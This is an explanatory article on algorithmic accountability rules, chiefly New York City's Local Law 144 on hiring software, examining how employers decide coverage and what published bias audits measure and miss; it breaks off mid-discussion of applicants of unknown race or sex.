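# Algorithmic accountability rules that proved hard to audit, and what followed

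## What an accountability rule needs in order to be checked

Algorithmic accountability rules are laws and government directives that put duties on organisations using software to make or help make decisions about people. The software might rank job applicants, score a customer's credit or sort claims for a public benefit. Depending on the rule, the organisation may have to commission a bias test, explain a decision to the person it affects, assess the system before using it, or list it publicly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and contains one of the earliest such duties. Canada issued a directive for its federal departments in 2019, and New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021.

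Several of these rules proved hard to enforce because people outside the regulated organisation could not find out whether it had complied. In some cases they could not find out whether the rule applied to it at all. How strict the rules were had little to do with the difficulty.

### Three separate questions

A rule is checkable if someone other than the regulated party can obtain enough evidence to establish whether that party followed it. That person might be an inspector, a hired auditor, a journalist or a rejected applicant. A regulator with a subpoena can check things that an applicant with a web browser cannot, so whether a rule is checkable depends partly on who is checking. Checkability is separate from strictness. Anyone can check whether a company posted a one-page form on its website by 1 March, though such a duty requires almost nothing of the company. A duty to treat all applicants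 fairly requires far more, but establishing a breach may take years of litigation.

Arguments over whether a rule "works" tend to mix up three questions: whether the party complied, whether anyone can establish that it did, and whether compliance reduced the harm that lawmakers had in mind. An employer may comply by having its hiring software audited and publishing the report, but on a page so hard to find that nobody outside knows. Another employer may have no report on its site, perhaps because it broke the law and perhaps because it uses no such software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers under New York's law and found only 18 audit reports, so it could give a rate of proven compliance but no rate of breach. Even full, documented compliance would not show that the harm had been reduced, since an employer can test its software every year, publish the results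 and go on rejecting the same people.

### The steps from a rule to a finding of breach

Six things must be in place to establish that someone broke a rule, and each depends on the ones before it. For example, a large fine does not deter a company that can plausibly deny that the rule covers it.

1. A definition of whom the rule covers. This works best when it turns on facts visible from outside, such as whether a business serves food, and badly when it turns on what managers do with a piece of information in private.
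2. A standard, or at least a measurement with a fixed method. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an AI audit as an evaluation against predetermined criteria. Without such criteria two auditors can examine the same system, report different figures and both be right.
3. Access to evidence, meaning the system itself, its data, or records of how people used it. Somebody has to have kept those records.
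4. A checker who is competent and has no stake in the result.
5. A record, public or official, of the results. A good one also shows who has filed nothing.
6. Someone with the power and the staff to act on a breach.

Restaurant inspection in New York City has all six. The NYC Health Department's *Food Service Establishments* says that the department inspects every such business and can close one that operates without a valid permit, so there is little doubt about which businesses are covered. Inspectors add up points for violations. Under the 2012 scheme in the department's *How We Score and Grade*, food held at the wrong temperature adds at least 7 points, unwashed salad at least 5 and badly sanitised utensils at least 2, and a total of 13 or less earns an A. Inspectors can see the evidence in the kitchen, and re-inspections are unannounced. The grade is posted at the restaurant, and the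 results are published on the department's website. The website lists a restaurant that has not yet had a graded inspection as "Not Yet Graded", so the public can tell why its grade is missing. Owners who dispute a grade get a hearing before a city tribunal.

Financial audits are a closer parallel to algorithm audits, because a company usually hires its own auditor. Supervising the auditors is meant to make up for that. Cen and Alur point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain, which oversee audit firms. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, add that auditing in established fields such as finance also depends on mandatory publication and standards of practice for auditors.

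A checkable rule does not necessarily do any good, and the evidence from restaurants is mixed. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks of foodborne disease had scored no differently, on average, from restaurants without. None of the twelve violations that inspectors cited most often was a critical hazard. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, which suggests that scores depended on the inspector as well as the state of the kitchen. By contrast, *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found an improvement when it compared New York City with the rest of the state before and after the city introduced letter grades in 2010. After the change, *Salmonella* infections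 in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. This is an association in one city over five years, and other things may have changed there too.

Still, researchers could at least study whether restaurant inspections and grades worked. Tennessee had scores for restaurants with and without outbreaks, and New York had a known date on which grading began for everyone. Nobody knows which employers use software covered by New York City's hiring law, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers therefore cannot tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination.

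### Four kinds of rule

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) was the first law to require one for commercial software, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain hiring and promotion tools.

The GDPR's right to an explanation lets a person subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. The right has existed in this form since May 2018, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) clarified only in February 2025 that the controller must describe the procedure it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. The person affected does the checking, and sees only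 their own decision, not the system or anyone else's case.

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely effects and safeguards, usually completed in advance by the body that wants to use the system. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave federal institutions a year to comply. Under the directive, the senior official in charge of a programme must complete an assessment questionnaire before the system goes into production, publish the final results, and update them when the system's functions change. The results determine which further safeguards apply. Since 2018, the GDPR has required a related assessment of high-risk processing of personal data before the processing starts.

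A public register is a published list of the algorithmic systems that a government uses. New York took an early step towards one with a 2017 law. According to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), the law set up a task force to survey the "automated decision systems" in city agencies and did not directly apply to private companies. Anyone can read a register's entries, but to notice that a system is missing, a reader must know about it from another source.

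### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 became law in December 2021 without the mayor's signature. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). An AEDT is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in screening people for a job or promotion.

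An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must let candidates request an alternative process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

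The civil penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

The core of the audit is an impact ratio for each group. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

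Local Law 144 sets no maximum level of bias. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has done what this law requires and may keep using the tool, even though the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers claims under them to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The public can report a missing audit, summary or notice to DCWP itself, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, so an employer that never posts its tool's ratio breaks the law even if that ratio is a near-perfect 0.98.

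On paper, a penalty case can go to a tribunal in the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, where restaurant owners also contest their grades, but the earlier steps differ from those for restaurants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't approve a list of auditors or keep a central collection of their reports, and employers hold the evidence that would show whether the law applies to them. The department's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* lists keeping records of which tools a company used, and how, as a compliance tip. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, though DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This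 in New York City* (2026).

### Vendors, deployers and the missing evidence

An automated decision usually involves both a vendor, which builds or sells the system, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. Most employers that use AEDTs lease them, but Local Law 144 puts every duty on the deployer. DCWP's guidance states that the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its tool, though it may commission one. Groves and colleagues attribute this choice mainly to jurisdiction, since a city can regulate employers within its limits but most companies that build hiring software are legally based elsewhere.

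The party with the duty therefore often lacks the evidence to fulfil it. The vendor holds the training data and the model, and may treat both as trade secrets. An employer that wants an audit has to persuade its vendor to cooperate, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements sometimes kept them from getting the data they needed. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) adds that recruitment platforms may hold the applicant data an audit needs and have no obligation to share it.

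Moving the whole duty to the vendor would not solve this, because the vendor also lacks evidence. It may have no reliable demographic data on applicants, and it sees little of how each customer sets up the tool. It also cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives the score, which helps determine whether Local Law 144 applies.

Sharma and Molamohammadi's most troubling case is a pipeline from several vendors in which every component passes its own test but the combination discriminates. For example, a program that reads CVs might misread foreign qualifications slightly more often than domestic ones. These errors do little damage until a second vendor's ranking model weights qualifications heavily and the employer interviews only the top tenth. Each party can then honestly report that its own part looked fine, and none can see enough of the pipeline to find the fault.

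The same split exists outside hiring. In the Austrian dispute behind the EU court's 2025 ruling, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The operator turned the customer away, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had arrived at the assessment, and the Austrian court held that it had the duty to explain.

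Canada's directive secures audit access through procurement. When a department uses proprietary software for automated decisions, it must ensure that the government keeps the right to access and test every released version for an audit or investigation, and to bring in outside reviewers. A national government can write these rights into a licence, but a mid-sized employer leasing a popular screening tool has much less bargaining power, and Local Law 144 gives it no right to demand the same from the vendor.

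## How New York's hiring law lets employers decide whether they are covered

Every duty in Local Law 144 depends on whether an employer's software is an AEDT, and the employer decides this itself. It does not have to ask DCWP for a ruling, and if it concludes that its software is not covered, it has nothing to file or publish. The definition depends on both the software and how much weight people inside the company give to its output, and the second part has caused most of the trouble.

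### The definition, clause by clause

Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes the statutory definition in full. It starts with a process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". This could cover much ordinary office software, but DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows it. The technique must produce a prediction or a classification, and a computer must at least partly determine which inputs to use and how much weight each gets. A model that has learned from past hires which CV phrases are associated with success meets this condition. A program that applies a manager's fixed scores, such as five points for a degree and ten for fluent Spanish, probably does not, although it also ranks people and can put one group at a disadvantage. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the statute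 also excludes junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases by name.

The law covers only a process that issues "simplified output", such as a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. Tools that only translate or transcribe are excluded. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected to that exclusion in a letter included in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The group argued that transcription software has a known racial bias and that a scoring tool may then work from the faulty transcript.

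The tool's output must also feed into an employment decision, which can be screening at any stage or the final choice. But guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection counts only decisions about people who have applied for a specific position or whom the employer is considering for promotion. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a bank of CVs and choose whom to invite to apply. The job must have a link to the city, usually an office there where the person will work at least part of the time, and a job advertisement will often show this link.

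The last condition is that the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The final rule recognises only three ways of doing this:

1. Sole reliance: the employer relies on the output and considers nothing else.
2. Greatest weight: the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. Overruling: the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

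The greatest-weight test has some odd results. Data & Society, a research institute, asked DCWP about a score that counts for 20% of a decision alongside eight other factors at 10% each. The law covers that score because it outweighs each of the other factors. A score worth 49% next to an interview worth 51% would not be covered. The NYCLU pointed out that an employer could use two automated tools with equal weight without either being covered. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI systems, told DCWP that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision, so hardly any would have these percentages.

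### How the wording narrowed

DCWP, rather than the City Council, wrote the three tests. They first appeared in DCWP's September 2022 *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. The overruling test was broader in that draft, applying when an employer used a score to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. ADP, a payroll and personnel software company, welcomed the draft because it limited the law to cases where the tool was the primary factor and excluded "supplemental uses."

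In December, DCWP's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) dropped the words "or modify". DCWP said it wanted to make sure the definition was "focused". The deletion matters because scores often shift a judgement without reversing it. A recruiter who moves an applicant from fifth place to tenth after seeing a low score has modified a conclusion but arguably not overruled it.

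Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe any use of an algorithm as part of "a holistic inquiry" in which no factor dominated, and that violations would be hard to uncover and harder to prove. The firm asked DCWP to restore the words "or modify" and to delete the greatest-weight condition. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, warned that employers could call a tool's outputs "recommendations", which staff would then rubber-stamp or hesitate to contradict.

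BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, wrote that employers very rarely used tools in any of the three ways. Interview software, for example, tends to show personality scores on the same screen as an applicant's other details, so an employer can always say the recruiter looked at both. BABL AI stood to gain from wider coverage, but Data & Society, which does not sell audits, also thought the definition would exclude most tools on the market.

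Business groups wanted the law narrower still. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to delete the greatest-weight and overruling tests, which would have left sole reliance as the only test, and to exempt automated searches of CVs for skills or experience. It argued that employers facing a labour shortage needed software to consider more applicants. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, had told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a single year. It wanted an exemption for healthcare, mainly because of the ten-day notice period.

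BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Workday, commented on tools that produce a score but let the user override it. The draft rule did not say whether a company using such a tool would have to produce records showing that its staff did not rely on the score alone. BSA took this to mean that no such records were required, and asked DCWP to confirm it. The definition in the final rule does not require any.

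In April 2023, DCWP gave neither camp everything it wanted. It kept the two tests that the Chamber wanted to remove, but did not restore "or modify". It also widened the technical part of the definition by no longer requiring that a model's inputs and parameters be refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. More kinds of software could now qualify, but only if employers used them in one of the three ways. The law firm Proskauer told its clients that this "narrow definition" had survived.

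### One scorer at two employers

Suppose two Manhattan firms lease the same software, which scores each applicant's CV from 0 to 100. Each firm receives 1,000 applications for similar jobs, and 600 of those applications score below 60.

The first firm sets the system to reject everyone who scores below 60. The score alone determines what happens to those 600 people, so the firm must get a bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

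The second firm shows the score to its recruiters. It tells them in writing that the score is one factor among several, along with experience, education and the covering letter, and that none counts for more than the others. If the recruiters follow this guidance, the law does not apply. But if they sort the list by score and never open an application below 60, the score alone has again decided the outcome for 600 people, and without an audit the firm is breaking the law, whatever its guidance. Recruiters may well do this. Data & Society told DCWP that people whose organisations encourage them to trust the computer follow its predictions "the vast majority of the time", even when prompted to use their discretion.

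Applicants to the two firms fill in similar forms and receive similar rejections. To find out whether the law covers the second firm, an inspector would need the system's settings, a log of which applications the recruiters opened, and probably interviews with the recruiters, all of which the firm controls. A rejected applicant can complain, but DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and someone who received no notice may not know that a tool was used. Wright and colleagues observe that the same person could encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one.

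### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job applicant's position in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Some of them worked at Data & Society, which had opposed the definition, but they published their archive so that others could check the findings.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students learned what audit reports and notices looked like, then searched for them as a job seeker would. They had up to 30 minutes to check each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked whatever the students flagged. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports also emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, and the replies turned up two more audit reports.

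The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of 511. Most of the list came from Cornell's records of where its graduates had found work, so it leans towards professional jobs. It also included employers from an earlier pilot, in which the researchers had searched for published audits. Including those employers should, if anything, have raised the number of audits in the sample.

Even so, the search found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

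That left 373 employers without an audit report. The researchers declined to call any of them violators because nobody outside the companies knew how many used covered tools. The students' findings could mean that every covered employer had published its audit, if only the 18 with reports used covered tools, or that 91% had failed to publish, if 200 used them.

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The term describes what the public can know about an employer, not a legal status somewhere between compliance and breach. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and under the city's rule these range from having no duty at all to deliberately breaking the law:

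| Reason for finding nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses an AEDT but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is using the tool |
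| It sends notices by email or post | No, as regards the notice; the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because posting must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Even the 18 published reports are not a reliable count of covered employers, because cautious employers sometimes publish audits that the law does not require of them.

### How employers responded

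Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Those that chose to reply may not be typical of the rest.

Law firms had already told clients to check whether the law covered their tools. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) advised employers to list their tools and determine whether each met the definition before arranging an audit. Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit if its output fell outside the three tests. This is proper, routine legal advice, but an employer that knows which tools are covered can also arrange its hiring to avoid coverage.

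One company told the researchers that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Other employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. They could still be covered, because the law also applies when a score counts for more than any other factor. There is less evidence that employers have deliberately given scores less weight. The rule gives them a reason to do so, but outsiders could not see the change. ForHumanity, a charity that develops criteria for AI audits, told DCWP in January 2023 that vendors were already using the technical part of the definition to avoid the law, but it did not name any of them in its letter.

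Some employers that did publish made their documents hard to find. The students found them in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Many searches failed after 30 minutes, and on average the students clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Although the students were trained, only 31% of the records they identified as possible audit reports were audit reports. Some of this may be carelessness, since employers had little guidance on where to put the documents. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT, so it could comply without conceding that the law applied to the tool.

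Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that other employers with covered systems had paid for audits and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down its audit before their study began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

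An employer whose audit finds a ratio below 0.8 can save money by withholding it. Withholding risks daily fines from the city, but publishing gives evidence to rejected applicants and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish because a city requires it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore be advising clients that breaking Local Law 144 is safer. They infer this from the incentives and the auditors' accounts and do not cite any actual advice. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers were withholding the bad ones, though this does not prove that they were.

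### Employers that may owe nothing

Many of the employers without audits may be complying with the law. Some use no hiring software, or use it only to schedule interviews or find people to invite. Others may treat a score as a minor factor. If critics BABL AI and Data & Society were right that the definition would exclude most tools, then most of the missing audits are probably not breaches, and the low count reflects the rule's narrow coverage more than employers ignoring it.

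DCWP says it sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but it is weak reassurance because the agency relies on complaints, and the people who would have to complain often cannot tell that software scored them.

Exempting employers that rely less on scores also has some merit. An employer that stops rejecting people automatically and has recruiters read the applications has arguably done what the law's supporters hoped for. Its applicants may not be treated more fairly, though, because recruiters have biases too and the law does not require anyone to measure them.

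Wright and colleagues accept that regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule applies to them. They object to combining that discretion with a law that depends on the public noticing breaches. They would define an AEDT by what it produces, so that any system giving a score or ranking from job seekers' data would need an audit, however the employer claimed to use it. Both firms in the Manhattan example would then be covered, and an inspector could establish this from a software contract without reconstructing what the recruiters did. But employers whose recruiters barely glance at the score would also have to pay for audits, which is the burden ADP and the Chamber of Commerce wanted to avoid. Applicants would still need a way to learn which employers had bought the software.

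## What the published bias audits measured and missed

When an employer accepts that Local Law 144 covers its software and posts an audit, job applicants get a table of impact ratios. Even if the auditor follows the city's formulas exactly, these ratios can reveal little about how that employer's applicants fare. This can limit what applicants learn from the published ratios, most of which are close to 1 and suggest that the software treats groups alike.

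### How auditors calculate the ratios

An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, DCWP's final rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. A full audit has 23 such ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations of the two.

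A ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines and, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes, is not the legal test of discrimination. But a public summary from pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments, describes ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 as "Evidence of Bias above Legal Threshold".

Some ratios depend on only a few people. DCWP's rule includes an example audit of a "culture fit" score with 168 applicants. Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33. One more Asian woman above the median would raise it to 0.44. Holistic AI, an audit firm, raised the problem of small samples in a January 2023 comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. DCWP did not set a standard for statistical significance.

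DCWP lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a sample is big enough. In the specimen audit, 2% is about three people, so the exemption doesn't cover a group of four. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) audits Eightfold software that scores how well applicants match a job. Its race table covers 10.6 million applications, so the exemption could have covered a group of 200,000. BABL AI reported the small groups' ratios anyway. Other auditors often did not, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing ratios were frequently those of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and of American Indians and Alaska Natives.

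The formula also assumes that selection is good for the applicant. HackerRank has a tool that flags suspected plagiarism. If such a tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women, the women's ratio is 0.5 even though the men are worse off. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues left HackerRank's tools out of their analysis of ratios.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the cut-off

For a scoring tool, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview. The women's impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33, but the employer publishes a ratio of 1.

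DCWP's first draft would have been worse because it compared groups' average scores, which tend to be close together even when few members of one group reach the cut-off. If men average 75 and women 65, the ratio is 0.87, yet an employer with a cut-off of 70 might reject most of the women. DCWP switched to using the median as the cut-off in December 2022. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, accept that this was an improvement but argue that no single cut-off can detect bias reliably. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits, but anyone can check their argument with simple arithmetic.

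In one example, two groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the cut-off is the median, the ratio of the groups' pass rates is always 1, however different the spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, a cut-off of 60 passes about 5% of the narrow group and 24% of the wide one, so the narrow group's ratio is 0.2. With a cut-off of 40, the narrow group has the advantage, and the wide group's ratio is about 0.8.

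Filippi and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. Testing each model by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule. In three, the ratio fell below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, and in one, only at the median. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.89 on average scores, 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. The median was therefore usually adequate here, but this company's cut-off was near the middle of the range, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% has a cut-off much further from the median.

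Many employers have no fixed cut-off score for candidates. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) covers a Gem tool that shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates. BABL AI compared how often each group scored above the median, as the city requires, but a recruiter may stop reading long before the middle of the list.

For such cases, Filippi and colleagues propose measures that use every possible cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants. Local Law 144 requires only R(0.5). An auditor could instead report the average of R(p) over all values of p, or the share of values at which R(p) is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who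 knows the employer's real cut-off should use it instead.

### Finding the audits

Gerchick and colleagues carried out the largest study of what employers published. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate had criticised the city's rule, but the team released its data and code. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. When they found one report on an auditor's site, they searched there for more. They also compared lists with other researchers.

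By early November 2024 the team had 44 published audit reports from 31 employers and vendors. A report may contain several audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. These reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. The team had no way to know how many more existed.

Reports were also hard to preserve because employers and auditors often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could check its figures, so they had to drop it. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have broken the annual requirement, but some may have stopped using the tool. Some of the 13 successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before.

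The audits often lacked basic details. In 86% of them, the team could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. The team could not identify the job in 62%, but the law does not require audits to state it. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

### Whose applicants are in the data

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, an audit should use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool assessed. An employer may rely on test data, meaning any other data, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department's guidance lets the auditor decide how much is too little. It also sets no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility", but the auditor has to disclose where the data came from.

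Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; they could not tell which the other 9% used. In a test-data audit of a tool from Landed, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that picks random numbers from a range. When scores are random, every large group gets about the same scores, so the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another audit's test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

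An audit that uses historical data can hide a disparity at one employer, because the auditor may pool the records of several. Suppose one employer has 450 male and 450 female applicants and advances half of each. A second employer has 50 of each and advances 30 men and 15 women, a ratio of 0.5. Together they advance 255 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.94. Because the second employer contributed its data, it can publish the pooled ratio as its own audit result. DCWP's guidance does not require the employers to have used the tool for the same type of job.

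Pooling data is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, and a new customer has no records. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

The pooled figures in the audit that Pfizer posted are hard for readers to check. That audit, DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), covers assessments by HireVue, a hiring software company, at several employers. DCI calculated each group's selection rate and impact ratio separately for every employer's setup and then averaged them, using a geometric mean for the ratios. It warns that readers cannot calculate the pooled ratios from the pooled selection rates. In the results for a communication test, Hispanic women have an impact ratio of 0.93, even though their selection rate of 0.70 is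 slightly higher than the comparison group's 0.69.

Some results also appear in more than one audit. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the HireVue audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably share some underlying analyses. They call these repetitions "silent duplicates" because they are not disclosed. All the duplicates they found were in DCI's audits. The city allows employers to share an audit, so this is not necessarily a breach, but it means the 116 audits are not all independent tests.

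An employer can also narrow the data by leaving out a region or a period, and DCWP says only that the audit should explain why. Cen and Alur point out that the rule also leaves open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. That choice can decide the result. If women have a ratio of 0.85 at the software stage and 0.85 at the interview, their combined ratio is 0.72.

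### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, while the earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. These figures can both be right because Wright and colleagues counted single ratios, 386 of them from 13 reports, while the 53% counts whole audits, and a full audit has 23 ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full audits (1 − 0.96²³) would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough check, since real ratios are not independent and many audits omit small groups. The later sample is also larger and covers another year.

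Gerchick and colleagues also counted the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets. Of these sets, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. None of those were sets by sex alone, so an audit that compared only men and women would have missed them all. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

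More surprisingly, 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the auditor should divide by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from DCI and covered HireVue tools, so the 54% largely reflects one auditor's method rather than confusion across the industry. DCI needed a single comparison group for all the employers in a pool, and it chose the group with the highest selection rate among those with enough data at enough employers. Groups with less data could therefore have higher selection rates than the comparison group, which produced ratios above 1.

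The choice of comparison group can hide a low impact ratio. In the Pfizer report's results for an agreeableness test, DCI compared everyone with Black women, whose selection rate was 0.62. Asian women, the most selected group, had a rate of 0.76 and an impact ratio of 1.22. Women of two or more races had a rate of 0.58 and a ratio of 0.87, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Their ratio falls below that threshold if they are compared with Asian women, to 0.76 using the selection rates or 0.71 using the published impact ratios. Both figures are rough because of how DCI averaged the data, and there were only 52 women of two or more races.

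### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Auditors can calculate ratios only for applicants whose sex or race they know. In 83% of the audits this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. DCWP requires auditors to publish the number of people they left out, and it does not let them infer race or sex, for example with software. This avoids errors from bad guesses, but it leaves readers with no estimate of how the excluded applicants fared.

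Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference those people could make. Suppose *n* known members of a group applied and the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group. The selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

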